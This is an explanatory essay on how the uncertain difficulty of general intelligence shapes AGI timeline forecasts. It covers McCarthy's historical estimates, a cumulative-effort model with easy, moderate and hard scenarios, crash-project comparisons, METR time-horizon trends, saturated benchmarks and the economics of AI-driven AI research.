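# How the difficulty of general intelligence affects AI timelines: the easy, moderate and hard scenarios

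## What "difficulty" means, and the three scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers have been forecasting its arrival since the 1950s, and their dates have never agreed, in large part because nobody knows how much of the scientific problem remains. In December 1972, for example, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years. He gave this estimate in draft notes justifying continued support for his Stanford laboratory from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

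McCarthy's range was so wide because the field had not yet identified all of its main problems. The programs of the time did well on tasks that needed only mental mechanisms researchers already understood, and he saw the field's job as finding the other mechanisms and programming them. He thought this would take at least one "major stroke of genius" and possibly several. Perhaps the rest would take only a few years after that, or perhaps many discoveries would have to follow one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a field makes one such discovery every ten years. The wait is then 10 years if it needs one more discovery and 400 years if it needs forty. The pace of research is known exactly in this example, so the 390-year range comes entirely from not knowing how many discoveries are needed.

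The laboratory had started with a bolder forecast. In the 1960s it aimed to build a working artificial intelligence within a decade, according to Markoff's (2011) obituary of McCarthy in the New York Times, and by 1972 the decade was nearly up. McCarthy kept to the wider range afterwards. People often asked him when the breakthrough would come, and he answered "five to 500 years", according to the Los Angeles Times, in *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011). Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and the earliest use of that line he could find was from 1977. The 1972 notes are five years older and also contain the argument for it.

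Muehlhauser also reports a survey from the same year in which 67 British and American computer scientists disagreed about when computers would have adult human intelligence: 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

### Effort, difficulty and dates

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It is most useful as a probability distribution, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey of the most cited living AI scientists in 2014. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070 of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In a companion study on timelines that discusses the survey, Muehlhauser (2016) gave his own 70% interval as roughly 10 to 120 years and called even that range unstable.

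*Inputs* are the money, computing power, researchers' work and data that people put into the problem. *Cumulative effort*, written R, is the sum of all inputs up to a given date, on a scale where today's total is 1. *Difficulty*, written D, is the cumulative effort needed to achieve AGI, so AGI arrives when R reaches D. If D is 2, the effort so far is half of what AGI requires. If D is 1,000, it is a tenth of a percent.

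This is a simplification. Adding dollars, chips and years of thought into one total requires an exchange rate between them, and nobody has established one. Effort can also be wasted, since a thousand researchers on a mistaken approach add to R without learning much that helps. D therefore has to mean the effort AGI will actually take, including dead ends. Forecasters have to guess that number in advance, though it could be known once AGI is built.

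### Three things that "hard" can mean

People who call AGI hard may mean that building it would take a lot of resources, that it requires ideas nobody has had yet, or that no machine could ever achieve it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Human-level intelligence could be expensive to build even if it requires no new ideas. In an article for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) described a few people who expected to reach it by writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. If they were right, the main obstacle was money, and a large enough budget would bring the date forward.

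McCarthy reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that nobody could predict when AI would reach general intelligence. He went further than many of them, because he thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough and that people just hadn't known how to program them.

He made the same point in a much-repeated remark about Einsteins and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Markoff gives it as 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the project's resources, while BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. The version with a dated source comes from a 1977 article Muehlhauser found, in which McCarthy asks for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and wants the Einsteins first. The order matters because the Manhattan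 Project could turn money into a bomb only once physicists had discovered fission, and McCarthy thought that AI had yet to make its equivalent discovery.

McCarthy did not know how many such discoveries were missing. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, reports a conversation at a conference in Austin in which McCarthy said that AI might "fall to brilliance", meaning that the field needed only one Einstein. He thought AI was more likely a difficult science like genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's pea plants to the double helix.

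In practice, a shortage of money is hard to separate from a shortage of ideas, because money buys computing power, which can sometimes substitute for understanding. Chess programs reached grandmaster level this way. McCarthy complained that they had only some of a human player's mental mechanisms and made up for the rest with enormous amounts of calculation. Muehlhauser found that most AI scientists he spoke to expected software rather than hardware to be the bottleneck, but he doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly, since people often credit deep learning's recent progress to how well certain algorithms suited the graphics chips that ran them. Much of the present disagreement about difficulty is about how far computing power can replace understanding.

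Some have argued that intelligent machines are impossible. The philosopher John Searle held that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. The physicist Roger Penrose argued from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that in certain areas of mathematics no algorithm can be guaranteed to solve every problem. Penrose reasoned that since people routinely solve problems in those areas, they must be doing something that computers cannot. McCarthy replied that people cannot be guaranteed to solve every such problem either. If an argument for impossibility succeeded, D would be infinite and no amount of effort would be enough.

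Fewer people hold this position than have called AI "impossible". McCarthy listed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among those who thought AI impossible. But Muehlhauser noticed that in his 1965 report, Dreyfus often called a task impossible for a "digital computer" and made clear elsewhere that he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of his day. On this reading, Dreyfus was saying that the field lacked the right ideas, and a new technique could overturn that claim.

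Opinion today is spread across all of these positions. In early October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that current methods may be enough. Only 3.9% thought AGI was unachievable. The exact percentages are not very reliable because the sample is small, but the gap between the share who thought AGI needs a breakthrough and the share who thought it unachievable is too wide to be due to sampling error.

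### The easy, moderate and hard scenarios

In the easy scenario, D is so close to today's effort that even slow growth of inputs reaches it soon. If D is 1.1, cumulative effort that grows by 5% a year gets there in two years, and at 20% a year it takes about six months, so a very large difference in spending brings AGI forward by only about eighteen months. Competition determines who builds AGI first but hardly changes when. Governments and regulators would have to rely on roughly the laws and staff they already have. This assumes that somebody keeps working. If everyone stopped, R would stay at 1 and the problem would remain unsolved.

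Money and politics affect the date of AGI most in the moderate scenario, where inputs reach D within the forecast period if they grow quickly but not if they grow slowly. An investment boom brings AGI forward and a crash delays it, perhaps by decades. Rivalry between companies or states can raise spending, but it can also lead them to hide results from one another and duplicate work. Institutions have time to influence the date through taxes, research grants, chip export rules and safety requirements, which all change how fast inputs grow or how well people use them. Forecasters who believe in this scenario therefore have to forecast economics and politics as well as the science.

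In the hard scenario, no achievable growth of inputs reaches D within the forecast period, or no amount ever would. The difference doesn't matter to a funder who wants AGI by a certain year, but it matters to a forecaster, because a problem that needs a million times today's effort may still be solved with more time or a better idea. In this scenario nobody wins a race to AGI, although the competitors may recover their money on lesser systems. Those systems can still be useful or dangerous, so institutions have work to do even if AGI never comes.

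McCarthy's view that the field is short of ideas fits more than one scenario, depending on what produces the ideas. If ten times as many researchers would find the missing idea much sooner, inputs matter and the problem is moderate. If each discovery depends on the one before it, adding researchers barely speeds up progress, and a long enough chain of discoveries makes the problem hard. McCarthy also raised the possibility in 1972 that a single insight would leave only a few years of work. Such a problem would look hard until someone had that insight, and a forecaster watching R would get no warning that it was about to become easy.

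The three labels only have meaning relative to a forecast period. If D is 100, reaching it between 2026 and 2030 would require cumulative effort to more than triple every year. Each year's spending would have to be over twice the total of all previous spending, which makes the problem hard by any reasonable standard. If the horizon is 2060, growth of 15% a year is enough, while growth of 5% a year brings R only to about 5, so the same problem is moderate. The Stanford laboratory's first goal, set in the 1960s, was human-level AI within a decade. In hindsight, that was almost certainly out of reach on any budget, but this did not imply that human-level AI would stay out of reach for the following century.

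### How the definition of AGI moves the difficulty

D also depends on what counts as AGI, a term that has been loosely defined from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) groups with definitions based on economic substitution. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

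Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, show how much the choice of words can matter. The group asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter threshold than nearly all cognitive work. The group also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date for full automation of labor was 2098, 56 years later, though the two terms seem to describe nearly the same achievement.

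Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date for occupations by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have read the question that way, but the definition covers only whether such machines could be built, not whether they are deployed. The survey paper does not fully explain why the gap is so large, but suggests that the differing definitions and framings account for part of it. The gap also appeared in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and AI Impacts remarked then that the questions had "as always" received very different answers.

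Part of the remedy is to write the threshold down. Muehlhauser proposed a machine that, for 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, matches a median worker after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in the job market might instead choose 70% of occupations, a year of training and a cost no higher than the worker's, and would then be forecasting a different machine with a different D. Most forecasts Muehlhauser had seen were far less precise, and he warned that surveys may be averaging predictions of radically different things. The Cybernews poll suggests they still are, since 22.3% of the researchers who responded said that AGI already exists, which means that D is at most 1 for them. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* took this result as a sign of continuing disagreement over the definition.

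## When more money or effort changes the date

How soon cumulative effort R reaches the difficulty D depends on how fast R grows. If it grows continuously from today's level of 1 at a constant rate g, it will be e^(gT) after T years, and setting that equal to D gives the arrival time:

T = ln(D) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is ln of the yearly growth factor, so g is 1.10 if effort triples every year and 0.41 if it grows by a factor of 1.5. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, used the same expression to work out how long a growing field would take to cover every plausible difficulty of a research problem. He also noted that if yearly spending grows at a steady rate, the total spent so far grows at that rate too. This helps because recent spending is much easier to observe than total spending over seventy years of AI research.

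The values in this table are illustrative, and nobody knows which row describes AGI.

| Difficulty D | Years if effort triples yearly | Years if effort grows 1.5 times yearly | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 | 34.1 | 21.5 |
| Infinite (impossible) | Never | Never | None |

The date depends on the logarithm of difficulty, so even large errors in estimating difficulty change it relatively little. A forecaster who underestimates D by a factor of a thousand will predict a date 6.3 years too early if effort triples each year, and 17 years too early if it grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. Cotton-Barratt thought this fortunate for anyone choosing between research problems, since estimates of difficulty involve a lot of guesswork.

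AI's inputs have recently been growing at close to the required rate of tripling every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. It also offers a partial way to combine people and chips, by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. Suppose staff numbers grow 2.5 times a year and staff account for a third of spending, roughly their share in one estimate of the cost of training a model. If chips account for the rest, total effort triples every year. This is a rough calculation, because headcounts include people who do no research and many of the chips serve customers. Still, it makes D = 100 by 2030 less unlikely than it first appears, because reaching it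 would take four more years of growth slightly above the recent pace.

The threshold is a simplification. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), where Cotton-Barratt introduced it, assumes that spending D solves the problem completely and spending less achieves nothing. But AI companies sell partial results long before AGI, and the revenue pays for more chips. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, this creates a feedback loop between capability and investment, so g can depend on how well the research is going.

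### How many years does money save?

Extra money can bring the solution date forward in all three scenarios, as long as D is finite, although people often conclude that money matters only in the moderate one. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, a summary of Cotton-Barratt's work, gives the basic reason: people will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra work mainly makes the solution come sooner. How much sooner depends on the kind of work.

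Suppose effort is tripling every year, and a donor makes a one-time gift equal to all the effort the field has put in so far, after which spending returns to its old path. If D is 3, AGI arrives about four months early. If D is 1,000, it arrives about eight hours early, because by then the field does that much work in eight hours. Cotton-Barratt's general rule is that one extra dollar today brings AGI forward by one year divided by the number of dollars the field will be spending annually when it succeeds. A single gift therefore changes the date most when the problem is easy, and barely changes it when the problem is hard.

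If R instead doubles and stays at twice the path it would otherwise have followed, the field is where it would have been ln(2)/g years later. This saves exactly that much time for any D of at least 2. The saving is about seven and a half months when effort triples every year and 1.7 years when it grows by half every year. In practice a funder can double only future spending, so the saving is smaller when D is close to 1, but the difference is negligible when D is 1,000.

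Faster growth saves more years the harder the problem is. In the table, raising growth from 1.5-fold to threefold saves 1.7 years when D is 3 and 21.5 years when D is a million. The proportion saved is 63% in each case.

These calculations assume that other funders don't react. Cotton-Barratt made the same assumption and thought it could be wrong in either direction, since new money may attract more by showing that a field is promising, or may lead other funders to spend theirs elsewhere.

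They also assume that growth stays constant, and tripling can't go on for long. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in mid-2026 to exceed the cash their operations bring in. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace.

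Suppose effort triples every year for six years and then grows by 10% a year. R reaches 729 at the end of the boom. If D is a million, the rest of the way takes another 76 years, so AGI arrives in about 82 years rather than the 12.6 it would take if the tripling continued. Permanently doubling effort today would then save about seven years, because effort takes that long to double at 10% a year. If D is 100, AGI arrives during the boom and the doubling still saves only seven and a half months. Money therefore saves more time on the harder problem, contrary to the popular claim.

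Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled a more realistic slowdown. They forecast the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. OpenAI's spending projections imply that computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that target takes longer to reach and more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

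The forecast dates may already be too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but METR, which developed the measure, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The Whitfill model also assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research, which rules out a rapid acceleration from AI systems improving their own software. If that assumption holds, a slowdown will still delay harder targets more than easier ones, whatever the starting rate.

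### Whether AGI arrives by a given date

The popular claim does hold for the different question of whether AGI arrives by a fixed date. How fast inputs grow changes that outcome only in the moderate scenario, where the difficulty D lies between the levels that slow and fast growth would reach by then.

For example, suppose that over ten years, slow growth of 26% a year would bring R to 10, while fast growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year would bring it to 10,000. Suppose also that D could be anywhere from 1 to 10^12, with every tenfold range equally likely. This is a log-uniform prior, a common starting point when nobody knows even the order of magnitude. Of the twelve tenfold ranges, one is within reach of slow growth, three more are within reach of fast growth, and eight are beyond both. The problem is then easy with a probability of 8%, moderate with 25% and hard with 67%. Switching from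 slow to fast growth raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 8% to 33%.

Fast growth saves more years when the problem is harder. If D is 5, which counts as easy here, it brings AGI forward from 7.0 years away to 1.7. If D is a million, AGI moves from 60 years away to 15. A ten-year forecast counts that problem as hard and leaves out the 45 years saved, which would be a serious mistake in a plan for the rest of the century.

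The percentages also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the maximum plausible difficulty is a million instead of 10^12, the probabilities become 17% easy, 50% moderate and 33% hard. Extending the forecast to twenty years at the same growth rates, with the original maximum, gives the same result. A forecaster who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AGI is impossible would multiply each of the original probabilities by 0.9 and add 10% to the hard scenario, raising it to 70%.

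The size of the moderate scenario depends on politics and economics as well as science. If the slowest plausible growth were a doubling every year, R would still reach about 1,000 in ten years, and the moderate scenario would shrink from 25% to 8%. If a government can barely change how fast inputs grow, its choices are unlikely to determine whether AGI arrives by the date, even if the problem is neither very easy nor very hard.

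### Why doubling the effort may not double the speed

Ten thousand researchers working for one year would usually make less progress than a thousand working for ten, although we have treated them as equal so far. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the same effect in its model of AI research. Economists usually represent it by raising labour to a power below 1.

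Suppose, for illustration, that the power is 0.3. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by only 23%, so a ten-year project takes 8.1 years, not the five it would take if progress doubled too. To finish in five years, the project would need ten times the staff for half the time, which is five times the total effort. In this case D is not a fixed number, because rushing the project increases it.

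With the same power, a problem that needs a thousand times the progress made so far takes 21 years to solve if labour triples annually, compared with 6.3 years if progress kept pace with labour. A lasting doubling of labour saves about seven and a half months in both cases, because it gives the field today the staff it would otherwise have had that much later. The saving doesn't depend on how efficient those people are, but it is a much smaller share of 21 years than of 6.3.

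A *serial bottleneck* is a step that must wait for an earlier one and that extra people or money barely shorten. Such steps set a minimum time for the whole project. If a problem would take twelve years with today's staff, and four of those years go to steps that must be done in order, even unlimited staff would need four years.

Ord finds a similar limit in research done by AI systems themselves. He defines the *generation time* as the length of one cycle of the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. If that time stays fixed, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't fall further.

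Money can also be spent on an input that isn't the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. If researchers can't get chips for their experiments, hiring more researchers will do little to bring AGI closer. It is still unclear how far AI companies can substitute one input for another.

### Levin and Maas on the "runway" to AGI

In 1932, physicists could not have built an atomic bomb within three years even with 40% of US national income. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use this example to argue that how much money helps depends on how mature the science is. In 1932, nobody had yet broken the bomb down into problems such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives. By 1942, the Manhattan Project could assign a team to each problem.

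Levin and Maas use *surface area* to mean how easily people can divide up a problem and work on the parts at the same time. A problem has a small surface area if it needs a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs from a few exceptional people. As theory improves, the surface area grows and money buys more progress. In their terms, AGI would be on the *runway* once a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up the remaining work and finish it within several years.

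In the threshold model, effort spent before the runway adds to R but achieves little, while the same budget spent a few years later could be decisive. A discovery can therefore move a problem from the hard scenario to the moderate one with no change in spending.

To show what a crash project might cost, Levin and Maas compared several large programmes, using dollars and GDP from around 2020.

| Programme | Approximate cost per year | Duration |
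|---|---|---|
| LIGO gravitational-wave observatory | Under $33 million | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | $475 million | 10 years |
| ITER fusion reactor, projected construction | Just under $2 billion | 12 years |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| F-35 fighter aircraft, projected | $16 billion | 60 years |
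| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak share of GDP | $80 billion | 3.5 and 8 years |

They concluded that governments spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project only when they see an urgent strategic need, and that AGI could create one. They roughly defined a crash project as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing AI projects, which they thought was effectively beyond the means of private companies.

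Private spending has since overtaken that estimate. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal about $122 billion today, and NASA's whole budget at the height of Apollo about $244 billion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about six times the Manhattan Project figure, though not all of it is spending on AGI, since much of it pays for data centres that serve customers.

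A government project would therefore change the date less than it might have in 2020. If all $725 billion of the companies' spending counted as effort towards AGI, another $122 billion of public money would raise the total by 17%. If effort tripled every year and public money grew as fast as private money, AGI would arrive about seven weeks sooner. If only a tenth of the companies' spending counted, the same public money would multiply effort by 2.7, and AGI would arrive about eleven months sooner.

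Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI would eventually have a runway but that the field had not reached it in 2020, because basic discoveries about cognition might still be missing. They also considered that the field might already be on the runway and that making models like OpenAI's GPT-3 much larger might be enough. Finally, there might never be a runway. Researchers might continue without a clear plan until one insight that took few resources to find suddenly turned existing hardware and software into AGI. A crash project would hardly help in that case, even though very little work remained.

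They thought there was probably a runway, because the most comparable projects, including the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome, had all succeeded through large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, because a list of engineering megaprojects could not include a problem that somebody solved cheaply with a single idea.

Their evidence that the field was not yet on the runway came mainly from how people behaved. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a complete plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. No AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although five technology companies were each spending over $10 billion a year on research and development. By the same reasoning, the enormous investment since then suggests that companies have found ways to use more money. But they may be spending it because current AI products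 sell well, which wouldn't show that they know how to build AGI.

Levin and Maas therefore proposed looking for other signs that a single crash project could produce AGI. The most direct would be an agreed list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. The field does not seem to have such a list, since about half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Another sign would be a reliable *production function*, a formula for how much performance each additional unit of computing power, data or training time adds. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear what this function looks like for research on better algorithms, partly because human and AI researchers differ in ways that nobody understands well.

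They would also expect progress to depend more on equipment than on rare scientific talent, since a funder can buy chips more predictably than discoveries. They would expect each obstacle to have several promising ways around it, so that teams can try them at the same time and one failure doesn't stop the project. And they would expect researchers to be able to test ideas quickly, because a sub-problem that required years of training a robot in the physical world would limit the speed of the whole effort, whatever its budget.

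AI looks more ready by some of these standards than by others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models. Companies can run many of these experiments side by side. This suggests that they can pursue many improvements to current methods at once, but it doesn't show whether those methods lead to AGI.

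Governments could also misjudge when to start a crash project. DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what people would now call AGI, and Levin and Maas regard it as a crash project that began too early. They thought the risk deserved attention even if nine out of ten such attempts failed. A state that believes it can reach AGI quickly has to assume that its rivals can too, and it may start a project before the science is ready for fear of coming second.

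Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a similar sequence in part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project". Officials dismissed early warnings about an atomic bomb, he writes, and acted only after most of the scientists involved believed that one was near. He predicts that leading scientists, executives and officials will gradually come to agree that AGI is close. But AI companies have already spent more than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, even though researchers still disagree about whether the ideas needed for AGI exist.

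## The case that general intelligence is now easy to reach

People who expect AGI to be easy hold one of two very different views. On the *nearly-finished view*, the field already has the methods it needs, and companies have committed enough money to pay for the remaining work. On the *new-algorithm view*, today's methods will never produce AGI, but the right method will need so little computing power and labour that a small team could build AGI soon after the method is found.

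On the nearly-finished view, further growth in funding hardly matters because current budgets are enough. Suppose effort has been tripling every year and D is 1.5, so that AGI needs 1.5 times the total effort the field has put in so far. If the tripling continues, AGI arrives in 4.4 months. If budgets stay at today's level instead, it arrives in 5.5 months, only about a month later. A government that wanted a long delay would have to make companies switch off chips they already own, because slowing the purchase of new ones would come too late.

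The cheap-algorithm view holds that the obstacle is a missing idea, which large budgets have not produced so far. Most of the measurements are relevant to the nearly-finished view.

### Time horizons

The best-known evidence is the growth in AI systems' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how these are measured. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

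A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and suggests that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could manage tasks that take a person weeks.

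The trend is faster when it is fitted only to recent models. Dror Poleg's dashboard lists METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023, while *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, gets about three and a half months from the most recent models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. AI systems would get there in spring 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2028 at the slowest, a difference of less than a year.

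It is much less certain that the trend will continue. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month-long horizon is ten times that limit. METR also says it doesn't fit a curve that levels off because there is no slowdown in the data yet, so tiny changes in them would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't rule out a ceiling just above the range METR can measure.

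The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, a program can score them, and they need little background knowledge, so METR compares them to work given to a new employee or a freelancer. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

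Supporters of the nearly-finished view can reasonably reply that the gaps between fields may close quickly. If the horizon for some other kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a delay of 2.3 years at 129 days per doubling. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. But the reply depends on other fields improving about as fast as software does. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so slow progress in any large category of work would delay it, however long the software horizon became.

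### Benchmarks that models have overtaken

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have lowered the early score, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the best model in July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

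ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day, obtained with different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can keep track of. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

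The 37-point gap gives some support to the nearly-finished view, because it suggests that ordinary engineering around a model can supply some of what the model lacks. The gap also makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of general ability, since a person doesn't need special software to solve the same puzzles. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Both benchmarks show that models can reach high scores on hard tests very quickly once they start to make progress. They are weaker evidence of how much work remains before AGI. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, points out that models learn most easily by trial and error when success is indisputable. Tasks with checkable answers are therefore good for both testing and training, so we should expect models to improve faster on them than on work whose quality people argue about.

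### When AI does the research

The view that AGI is nearly built could be right even if today's models are not close to AGI in ability, because they might only need to be good enough at AI research to do the rest of the work themselves.

On this argument, a better model does more of the research, and the added research makes algorithms more efficient. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model does still more research. This cycle doesn't require buying more chips or hiring more people, so cumulative effort R grows faster than budgets and reaches D sooner than a forecast based on spending would predict.

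AI could greatly increase the supply of research labour. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks perhaps only tens of top researchers drive the biggest advances today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies.

More labour doesn't guarantee an acceleration, because discoveries may get harder to make. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure the returns to research with a number, r. If doubling research inputs doubles the efficiency of algorithms, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then progress speeds up by itself when r is above 1 and gradually slows when r is below 1.

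AI currently does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates with no growth in staff or chips, if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. The estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1 and e has to exceed about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

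To estimate e, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. AI gave engineers no clear benefit then, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That gain averages 9% per point over the 16 points, well below the threshold. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

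This conclusion is fragile. Their paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using a different one changes the threshold a lot.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research, r | Extra effort per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
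| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, 9% per point is enough. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one part of research effort. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

Averaging over 16 points also hides recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold in every row of the table. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which makes a recent rise plausible. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose"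 and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

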